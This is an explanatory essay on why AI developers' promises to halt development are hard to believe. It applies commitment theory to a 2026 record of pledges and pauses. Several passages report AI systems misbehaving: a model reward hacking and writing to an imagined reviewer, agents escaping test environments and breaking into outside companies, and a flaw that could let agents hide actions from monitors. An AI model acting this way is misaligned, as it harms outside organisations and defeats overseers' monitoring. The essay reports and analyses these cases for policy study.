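# Credible commitments to halt AI development under competitive pressure

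## Why a promise to stop is hard to believe

A credible commitment to halt AI development is a promise to stop building more capable AI models under stated conditions, made in a way that gives others reason to expect its maker to keep it. Several leading AI companies have published promises of roughly this kind. These promises are hard to believe mostly because a company makes them when it would lose nothing by stopping, but has to keep them when it may lose a great deal. Economists and political scientists call this the commitment problem, and had studied it for decades in house sales, flood control and nuclear threats before anyone applied it to AI.

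An invented company, Alder, announces in January that it will stop training its next model if the model fails a safety test, for example by showing that it can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. In June the model fails. Alder's engineers think they can fix the fault, but the work might take anywhere from three to nine months. Alder's closest rival, Birch, is three months behind and shows no sign of slowing down. If Alder stops, Birch could catch up or move about six months ahead, so Alder has a reason to break its promise.

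Everyone at Alder may have been sincere in January. Making the promise took only a press release, and it made a regulator less inclined to step in, safety-minded researchers more willing to join, and customers calmer. By June, Alder has already received most of those benefits, but nearly all of the sacrifice is still to come.

### Halting, pacing and the lead

Alder is a *frontier developer*, a company training AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A *training run* is the computation in which a model acquires its abilities, often lasting weeks or months on many thousands of chips. A *halt* is a stop to specified development work, such as a training run, until stated conditions are met. Alder can keep selling its existing models during a halt.

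*Pacing* means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. The word spread in July 2026, when 1,324 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison 2026). People use it loosely, though. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, counts a temporary pause as one of four ways to pace a developer, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). The others are minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, a time lag on the models that a company may use for its own AI research, and a ceiling on risk that outside assessors enforce. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) puts halting and pacing on a single scale, in a mathematical model where two competing firms each pick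 a speed from zero (pausing) to one (racing). But a promise to halt is easier to define than a promise to slow down, because a training run is either going or not, whereas "slower" needs a baseline that the parties can argue about.

For a halt, a developer's *lead* is the time a rival would need to reach its present capability. This is easy to confuse with how long ago the developer was at the rival's current level. The AI Futures Project, as reported in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, but that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader's frontier halted. Catching up could well take longer than the current gap if the rival has fewer chips or has been learning from the leader's products.

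What a developer sacrifices by halting depends on how long the halt lasts compared with its lead. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models) but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes "burning a lead" from "dropping out of the race". If Alder's repair takes three months, Alder burns its lead and restarts level with Birch. If the repair takes nine months, Alder drops out, at least for a while. In June, Alder does not know which of these it is choosing.

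Alder also cannot make Birch slow down. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that each company can slow only itself, so a company that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier and leave the world no safer. "No safer" is probably too strong because, as Carlsmith points out, a company that drops out can still put its resources into safety research that everybody uses. But managers under pressure could easily find the stronger version persuasive.

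### Able to stop, intending to stop, bound to stop

Public discussion tends to confuse the ability to stop with the willingness to stop. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The pause shows that a leading developer can stop, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI would stop if a rule required it and its managers wanted to continue. In a statement the same month, AI company employees asked for help building tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). That statement is also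 about ability, and signing it obliged nobody to use the tools.

A company can intend to stop without being committed to stopping. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's June 2026 statement that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if its leading competitors did the same and could prove it. This is a forecast by the company's present leaders of their own conduct. It may be sincere, but it can change if they change their minds or are replaced.

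A developer is *bound* to stop when something other than its managers' current wishes would prevent it from continuing or penalize it for doing so. A rough test is what would happen if Alder's leaders changed their minds in June. If training would continue and nobody would suffer for it, Alder was not bound. A *commitment device* is an arrangement that binds a developer by removing a future option in advance or attaching a penalty to it.

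Suppose Alder, an AI developer, promises to halt development in June. In game theory, a promise is credible if keeping it would be the rational choice when it falls due, a definition that *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses in its work on AI and the risk of war. If everyone can see that Alder would wreck itself by carrying on, they will expect it to stop even without a promise. The promise is hard to believe when Alder, looking at its own interests in June, would prefer to continue.

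### Gaining by giving up options

It seems odd that anyone could gain by having fewer choices. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explained how, and the essay became chapter 2 of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). (Schelling hit on the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of a famous book on game theory, "not the book itself", as Schelling, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, later admitted.)

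Schelling wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who wants the seller to believe that he will not pay more than $16,000. Saying so achieves little, because the seller knows that the buyer would still come out ahead at $19,000. So the buyer makes an irrevocable, enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Even a price of $16,001 would then cost him $21,001 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. The bet makes his claim true, and he only has to show it to the seller to be believed.

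Schelling also examined how such devices fail. If the seller cannot see and understand the bet, the buyer has made a "needless surrender of flexibility". The seller might also offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, so a contract binds only if the person who could waive it refuses to. People also escape commitments by reinterpreting them, which Schelling called casuistry. An AI developer could easily do this by claiming that the June test was badly designed, that the model that failed was only a prototype, or that a smaller run does not count as training.

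Most of Schelling's devices serve bargains and threats, and a threat that works never has to be carried out. Alder's promise to halt differs because once the test has failed, Alder must actually stop, with Birch three months behind. The arrangement therefore has to hold when stopping is harmful to Alder.

### Best in January, no longer best in June

A company can sensibly make a plan in January and sensibly abandon it in June, even if it has learned nothing that it had not allowed for. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that this requires neither weakness of will nor a change of aims. Economists call it time inconsistency.

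Their simplest case is a flood plain. Society would rather that nobody built houses there, but once the houses are standing, the best policy is to protect them with dams and levees. The government can announce that it will never build any, but people can predict that it will, so they build houses and the army engineers then build the dams. Patents present the same problem. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it. Hardly anyone proposes this, because it would discourage future inventors, so the law fixes the inventor's protection in advance.

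Kydland and Prescott put the point in a two-period model. Write x₁ and x₂ for what other people do in each period, π₁ and π₂ for what the policymaker does, and S for the value of the outcome, which depends on all four. People look ahead, so their early behaviour is a function X₁ of the policies they expect, including π₂. Their later behaviour is a function X₂ of those policies and of x₁. A policymaker who waits until the second period to choose π₂ takes x₁ as settled and sets

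∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

A planner choosing the whole course at the outset must also count the effect of the later policy on earlier behaviour, which adds a term to the left-hand side:

∂X₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁).

The two choices differ unless the extra term is zero. For Alder, x₁ is what the regulator, the recruits and the customers did in the spring because they expected a halt, and π₂ is the decision in June. The extra term is the value to Alder of having been believed. It counts in favour of stopping in January but no longer does by June, because nothing Alder does then can change what those people did in the spring.

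Trusting the people in charge is therefore not enough. Kydland and Prescott wrote that policymakers should follow rules because they otherwise pick whatever is best at the time, not because they are "stupid or evil". They recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see a breach, and suggested delaying any change to the rules, for instance by two years, except in emergencies. That exception is a problem for AI developers, because a failed test while a rival is three months behind is the sort of event a board would call an emergency.

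Promises from real developers are harder to believe than those of the policymaker in the model, whose aims stay fixed. Patell and Guest describe two further difficulties for the United States in reassuring its adversaries, and both apply fairly directly to companies. First, the gains from breaking a promise may grow until they far exceed a penalty that once looked large. If AI brings enormous economic growth, what counts as a fortune today may later be a small sum. Second, the people who decide may be replaced, or their aims may change as great power or wealth comes within reach.

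### Tying hands and sinking costs

Outsiders should therefore look for more than a statement. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, the political scientist James Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways leaders can show that they mean what they say. Leaders *tie hands* by setting up a penalty they will suffer only if they don't follow through, such as voters' anger at a broken promise. They *sink costs* by taking on an expense immediately, which they bear whatever happens later, as when a government mobilises troops.

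CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the distinction to AI in 2023. A public commitment to test models ties hands, because the company will look bad if it skips the tests. A large investment in testing facilities sinks costs. If Alder spends $200 million on a testing laboratory, the money is gone in June whether Alder stops or continues, so it doesn't affect the choice. If Alder had instead agreed to forfeit $200 million for training further after a failed test, it would lose the money only by continuing.

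Outsiders can still learn something about Alder's attitudes from a sunk cost, provided that a reckless company would not have paid it. Patell and Guest doubt that this condition holds when the prize is large enough. A state that means to exploit its advantage later has even more to gain from being trusted now, so it will readily spend the same amount. The same reasoning makes an expensive laboratory weak evidence of a future halt. The two categories do overlap in practice. Slantchev (2005) showed in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilising troops costs money and also improves the odds in any war that follows. Likewise, a laboratory that published every result would be a sunk cost and would also make a later breach harder to hide.

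### Ways to be bound, and their price

A developer that wants to be bound has four broad means, and it can combine them.

- It can remove the option. Schelling's example is the time lock on a bank vault, which makes it useless to threaten the manager. For AI this is mostly a hope so far. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that chips with built-in, enforceable limits on their use might take several more years to develop.
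- It can give the decision to someone else. Schelling imagined a buyer's agent with authority to pay $16,000 and no more, acting for a board of directors that cannot meet again for months.
- It can attach a penalty to carrying on, as the house buyer did with his bet.
- It can make the promise depend on what others do, which lowers the cost of keeping it instead of raising the cost of breaking it. Carlsmith thinks this more promising than the usual talk of a prisoner's dilemma implies. If catastrophe is likely enough when anyone rushes, a developer that expects its rivals to go slow may prefer to go slow too.

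All of these reduce flexibility, and the more tightly they bind, the harder it is to correct a rule that may turn out to be wrong. Alder's test might raise a false alarm. Birch might be the more careless company, in which case a halt would give it the lead. Anthropic has warned, in a passage that Felstead quotes, that a slowdown which lets the least cautious catch up "could leave everyone less safe".

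Fearon's model implies that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands creates a greater risk of war. But Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, examined the record since 1945 and concluded that leaders mostly avoid tying their hands. They fear being dragged into the wrong war, so they prefer to sink costs, and when they do tie their hands, they do so as loosely as they can. On Reiter's reading, every alliance treaty since 1945 contains language flexible enough to let a member stay out of a war, and there are no clear violations once that language is taken into account. The lack of violations may therefore mean only that the promises required very little.

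Reiter confines the claim to commitments to go to war, and expects people to bind themselves more tightly when they value credibility more than flexibility. A mistaken halt seems less harmful than a mistaken war because Alder can restart the run, though it may not regain its lead. But Alder's shareholders and staff would bear nearly all the losses from an unnecessary halt, while most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on outsiders. A developer that writes its own rule therefore has a strong incentive to leave itself a way out.

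*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the safety policies of twelve AI companies and found that most lacked a clear, binding commitment to halt if their safeguards proved insufficient. The best four scored 50 percent on this criterion. One of them, Elon Musk's xAI, had written that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". Anthropic's policy scored no higher, although it committed the company to pausing the training of more capable models. Anthropic has since withdrawn that pledge.

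## What AI developers promised and what they did

Few of the halts that AI developers promised match the ones they carried out. Anthropic made the best-known promise in 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026, before its models reached the levels at which it expected the promise to become very expensive to keep. Over the same year, Anthropic and OpenAI each stopped some of their training on several occasions. With one partial exception, they had not promised these halts.

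### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It was the first *frontier safety framework*, a published policy in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies. Anthropic's policy paired levels of capability with levels of safeguards, so that a model able to help someone make a biological weapon would need stronger protection against theft and misuse than an ordinary chatbot. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, explains that under the 2023 policy Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the next set of safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

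The *trigger*, the event or finding that requires a halt, was therefore a gap between capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic could always avoid a pause by building the safeguards early, and it hoped the pledge would push its staff to do so. This worked to some extent. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with making it develop better filters against requests about chemical and biological weapons, and in May 2025 it switched on ASL-3, the third of its safeguard levels.

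The 2023 version of the pledge also reserved Anthropic's right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent. Version 2.0, in October 2024, made this exception much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It would then work to persuade the US government to regulate. For Alder, the 2023 exception would apply only if Birch were about to cause a disaster, while the 2024 one would apply if Birch were merely careless and about as advanced as Alder, which is when a pause would hurt Alder most.

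Few people seem to have paid much attention to this. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from March and May 2025, dealt with other matters, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by describing "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic had already dropped a smaller promise. In 2023 it committed to define the fourth safeguard level, including the test results that would give early warning of it, before training any model that needed the third. It revised this commitment some months before the promise would have delayed a model, and in May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without having published the warning tests. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) reports that a spokesperson told the news site Obsolete that the 2023 text was "outdated" and that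 the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level. The main list of versions on its website did not mention the dropped promise, but a marked-up document linked from the same page did.

### The pledge goes, February 2026

One threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covered any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own aims. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". On 24 February, it published version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped both the threshold and the pledge to pause.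 The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic dropped the threshold to avoid crossing it, but outsiders can't rule that out.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests were much less decisive than it had hoped. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not establish that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards at the higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that security good enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model was "currently not possible".

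All of these rested on the argument that if Anthropic stopped while others carried on, less careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Williams and Freund report another argument that is relevant to anyone designing such a promise. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could lead to expensive safeguards or even a pause.

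Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but later warmed to it. They set out three options for Anthropic: keep the pledge and pause when it required a pause, keep it but use the escape clause at that point, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third, because a company relying on the escape clause would be tempted to argue that its contribution to the danger was small even when it wasn't. They also value the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic commits to assessing the overall danger from its models every three to six months, including some models that it uses only internally. But they think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted governments to act, whereas a report in which Anthropic admitted high risk but justified release would probably attract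 much less attention.

They were not more worried partly because they had "already thought it was unlikely Anthropic would actually pause". If that view was at all common among specialists, the pledge already had little credibility by February 2026.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a widely read commentary, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic was right to be open about changing its policy but argues that it broke promises that people had relied on, which made later agreements between companies and governments harder. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalled that, in conversations over several years, no Anthropic employee had described the policy as depending on what other companies did. Williams and Freund largely agree. They say the escape clause had made every commitment conditional in principle, but Anthropic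 gave the impression that the pledge was binding and did not correct it.

A company spokesperson quoted in City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* (2026) defended the change by saying that Anthropic had said "from the beginning" that it would need to revise the policy quickly. It had, but this freedom to revise also made the pledge weak. Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels", so it withdrew the promise before the only situations in which keeping it would have required much sacrifice. This was more honest than waiting and then breaking the promise, but the result is the same for anyone relying on the pledge, because Anthropic would not be obliged to stop when stopping was hardest. Williams and Freund compare three courses but leave out a fourth, which was to make the pledge hard to withdraw from the start, for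 instance with the delay on rule changes that Kydland and Prescott recommended. There was no such delay for Version 3.0, which took effect on the day Anthropic published it.

In a second post on version 3.0, Mowshowitz called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Later versions did not restore the pledge. In version 3.1, on 2 April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought fit, but did not commit to doing so. Version 3.2 gave the company's oversight trust a larger part in outside reviews, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, kept the outline of version 3.0, including an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors.

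OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set two levels of dangerous capability. The company must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model that reaches the lower level, called High. If a model reaches the upper level, called Critical, it also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI did not describe this as a pledge to pause, but following the rule would require the company to hold back work on a Critical model until the safeguards are ready.

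### The halts of 2026

The earliest known halt of the year came in the month when Anthropic dropped its pledge. The company paused *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for doing tasks well, on a model called Mythos Preview. Staff had seen the model *reward hacking*, or finding ways to collect the reward without doing the task properly. It had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it exploited a reward for honesty by piling up disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a copy of the model saved before the behavior appeared, changed the tasks and resumed training.

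In April, Anthropic froze all changes for about a month to its reinforcement learning environments, the collections of tasks and scoring rules it uses to train models. Its teams had been producing environments faster than anyone could check them. It had also found that some runs were accidentally training on the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic tries to avoid because a model might learn to hide its thinking. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. The freeze applied to one input to training, and Anthropic did not report that training itself stopped.

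Outsiders learned of both episodes from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, six months after the rollback. Anthropic had not promised either episode, and its description of them does not name any person or committee that gave the order.

OpenAI's first halt followed the July break-in, which reached the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer, while smaller runs and tests continued.

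In early August, OpenAI staff told a security conference that the company was slowing its testing, and on 7 August it announced a slower release for its next model, Astra, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), attributing the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking.

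The second cause makes this case the partial exception. The 2025 framework required safeguards during development at the Critical level, and OpenAI tightened them on evidence that Astra only *might* have reached it. Sam Altman presented the slowdown as keeping a promise. In a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), he wrote that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety. That account seems fair but incomplete. OpenAI had never said how long it would stop or how much of its work would be affected, and it was already dealing with a break-in that would have forced any company to make changes.

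OpenAI set some definite requirements for resuming work and left other decisions to its own judgement. It reviewed its research jobs one at a time and let each restart once it met the new security rules, which required stronger isolation from the internet and from other systems. Jobs involving Astra had to meet the strictest version, and many were still waiting on 18 August. OpenAI also required automatic monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models used tools. The monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If it raises a top-priority alert and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a definite rule for stopping, but it applies to a single job and not to the development of a model. For the largest run, OpenAI said only that it would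 gather "more evidence of alignment before proceeding", without naming a test, a date or anyone outside the company who would have to agree.

In the online discussion *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, one unimpressed commenter pointed out that the company seemed to be pausing only some of its training, and only for two weeks.

According to Axios, Anthropic said on 14 August that it would not be required to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. On 31 August the company disclosed that it had paused some testing and training after discovering in July that Claude models had got into three organisations' systems during security tests. It stopped outside tests of unreleased models' hacking abilities, briefly stopped its own, and suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Anthropic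 restarted the tests once it had built a monitor that could block an escape attempt as it happened. Most of the training restarted too, though some environments were still waiting for a manual check or a better monitor. The two statements are compatible, since the first was about what the policy required and the second about what the company chose to do, but anyone who read only the first would not have known that some training was probably on hold at the time. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) summed up the two companies' position as "neither is stopping".

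OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This halt was much broader than the summer's, covering reinforcement learning and all internal use of its frontier models. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (2026). OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments, fixed the holes they found, judged itself ready and resumed on 1 October. It published its explanation on 23 October. A day earlier METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One of these could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed the flaws affecting its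 live safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### Six weeks and 14 days

The last halt of the year came on 30 November, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would delay *pretraining* its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, but that Anthropic had raised the standards it wanted to meet before pretraining. It needed time to protect the model's *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts on human values and intentions. The company had moved dozens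 of technical staff to this work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026).

Anthropic announced this halt while it was under way. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* (2026) reported that the company will wait longer if its safety and security work still falls short in January. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of Alder's three-month lead over Birch.

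Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, 11 days after the company first sold shares to the public, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading is weak evidence, because share prices move for many reasons, but the rise gives no sign that investors saw the delay as a serious sacrifice.

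In the same essay, Amodei made a new promise that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to build more capable successors with less and less human work. Amodei called it an experiment and a small first step, and proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days.

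This is a better promise than the 2023 pledge in that it specifies what must stop, when and for how long, and applies even if Anthropic hasn't found a model dangerous. But it requires little of Anthropic. Developers generally test a new model for a while before relying on it, so some of the 14 days may add no delay, and Anthropic decides for itself which models advance the frontier and which research counts.

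In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls a 14-day wait per model generation close to worthless. He supposes that six more generations would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Six waits would delay that point by 84 days at most, and by less if anyone made useful progress during them. Häggström also objects that Amodei would not adopt the longer wait without guarantees that competitors would do the same. He argues that a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance of delaying that, whatever its rivals do.

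The AI Futures Project views the 14-day measure more favorably than the six-week one. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) assessed both with the group's model of AI progress, which forecasts, among other things, when AI will fully automate AI research and when it will be able to do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
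|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, applied to every new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, applied to every new model | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from wide ranges. The model estimates that the six-week delay to pretraining would add a median of only two or three days before dangerous capabilities arrive, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. The six-week delay achieves less than the 14-day wait because it happens only once, and Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime, so the January run will probably start from a better design than a November run would have. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it, would recur with each new model and slow the process by which one model helps to build the next.

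Amodei and Lifland are therefore measuring different things. Anthropic's next product may well reach customers six weeks late, which is a commercial loss when competitors are close behind, but the world may still gain only a few days. Lifland recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to seek an agreement with China.

### Evidence about a halt that would hurt

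Between February and November 2026, then, two companies in direct competition halted some part of their development work six times.

| Company and month | What stopped | How long | Public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | One reinforcement learning run, taken back to an earlier point | 3 days of training lost | 31 August |
| Anthropic, April | Changes to training environments | About a month | 31 August |
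| OpenAI, July to August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run | 18 August, partly earlier |
| Anthropic, after the July incidents | Higher-risk training environments and hacking tests | Several weeks, longer for some | 31 August |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | 23 October |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next model | At least 6 weeks | 30 November |

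This record gives some support to the view that developers will stop without being bound to, and it shows that competition does not make every voluntary stop impossible. Both companies were preparing to sell shares in August, when a reputation for falling behind could have been expensive, and OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". At least some of the halts were not for show, since Anthropic told nobody outside the company about the first two for months.

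The less generous reading, which fits the details better, is that these were short stops made at the companies' discretion, and that they reveal little about what either company would do if stopping seriously set it back. OpenAI's two pauses in reinforcement learning lasted 14 and 11 days, except for the run that it held back for longer. A developer three months ahead can pause for that long and still be ahead when it restarts. In Carlsmith's terms, the companies burned a little of their lead, and neither came close to dropping out of the race.

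The causes of the pauses also matter. After July, OpenAI had models breaking into other people's computers, and it has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Lawsuits, customers and regulators would make a company in that position want to stop for a while even without a safety framework. Alder's failed test in June is a harder case, because the harm has not happened yet and would fall mostly on strangers. The two companies' summer pauses also probably overlapped, which would have reduced what each lost by pausing, but nobody had arranged the overlap and Alder could not count on it.

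A list of halts also leaves out the occasions when a developer had grounds to stop and carried on. In a small example from Anthropic's August account, the company's automatic monitors flagged some training environments as faulty, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The cause was probably haste rather than policy, but the example shows how a developer can fail to stop when the people responsible are busy and the warning is ambiguous.

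One stop in 2026 plainly did not depend on the company's wishes. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, one of which Anthropic had released to the public three days earlier. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, while arguing that the order was unjustified. It restored full access on 1 July, after training a filter against the weakness that the government had cited (Perez 2026, *The Law of Stop*). The order applied to the use of finished models and did not cover training. But Anthropic stopped despite disagreeing, and none of the six halts in the table can be shown to have gone against the developer's wishes.

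The record gives decent grounds for expecting a leading developer to halt for a couple of weeks after a visible accident, but very little for expecting it to halt for many months because of a test result while a rival catches up. For the longer halt, there is only a statement of intent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The people who would have to change their minds are those with the most to lose from doing so. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), finds no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice if he is wrong. A modest test will come in January, when Anthropic must decide whether it is satisfied enough to begin the run it postponed.

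## Estimating the temptation to carry on

Alder can estimate in January how much it will want to break its promise in June. It has to compare what it would gain by continuing to train after a failed test with what it would lose. If the gain is larger, Alder and everyone else should expect it to break the promise.

### When keeping a halt pays

Alder has reason to keep the halt if

G ≤ dF + R + pH.

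G is the gain from carrying on, which comes mostly from not falling behind Birch. F is the penalty for breaking the promise and d is the chance that somebody detects the breach, so dF is the expected penalty. R is the loss of trust among customers, staff and regulators. In the last term, p is the chance that carrying on causes a disaster that a halt would have prevented, and H is the part of the harm that Alder itself would bear.

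The figures for Alder are invented. Suppose G is $5 billion, R is $2 billion, pH is $1 billion and d is 0.8. Without a penalty, Alder gains $5 billion by carrying on and loses $3 billion, so the expected penalty must be at least $2 billion. Because Alder would escape the penalty one time in five, F must be at least $2 billion ÷ 0.8, or $2.5 billion.

A halt also leaves expensive hardware idle, which is its most visible cost. If 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each sit idle for 42 days, the loss is 100,000 × 2 × 24 × 42, or about $202 million. Alder avoids this loss by carrying on, so G rises to about $5.2 billion and the penalty to about $2.75 billion. Idle chips are therefore a fairly small part of the temptation, and even this estimate probably overstates their effect, because Alder could use many of them to serve customers during the halt.

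The figure for R assumes that Alder loses trust whether or not anyone detects the breach. If it loses trust only when somebody does, d applies to R as well, and the original $2.5 billion penalty becomes $3 billion.

H is small because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose that carrying on adds a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would cost the world $2 trillion. The expected harm is $20 billion, four times the $5 billion Alder stands to gain. But if Alder is worth $100 billion, its own expected loss is only $1 billion. A rational Alder would therefore carry on, even though everyone else would want it to stop.

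G is the hardest term to estimate because it depends on how long the halt lasts. Suppose a three-month repair would cost Alder $2 billion in lost ground and a nine-month repair $11 billion, and Alder thinks the short repair is twice as likely. The average is the $5 billion used above. Now suppose three months pass and the model still fails. Alder has already lost $2 billion, which it can't recover, but restarting would save the other $9 billion. The penalty needed to keep it from restarting is now 6 ÷ 0.8, or $7.5 billion. A penalty set for the average case would therefore be enough when the halt began but too small three months later. Alder should calculate the penalty for the longest halt it means to keep, or promise only a short one.

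### How long the leads are

A developer's lead largely determines G, and the leading American developers are close together. From 2024 to early 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each came within about a month of the frontier at their best and fell roughly six or seven months behind it at their worst. A company in this group should plan for a lead of a few months at most, and for the possibility that it won't be ahead when its test fails.

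The gap between American and Chinese developers is wider. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, from December 2026, puts the current gap at six and a half months. It may be growing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, the gap could reach nine months because the US government has restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in other countries and American developers have made their models harder to copy.

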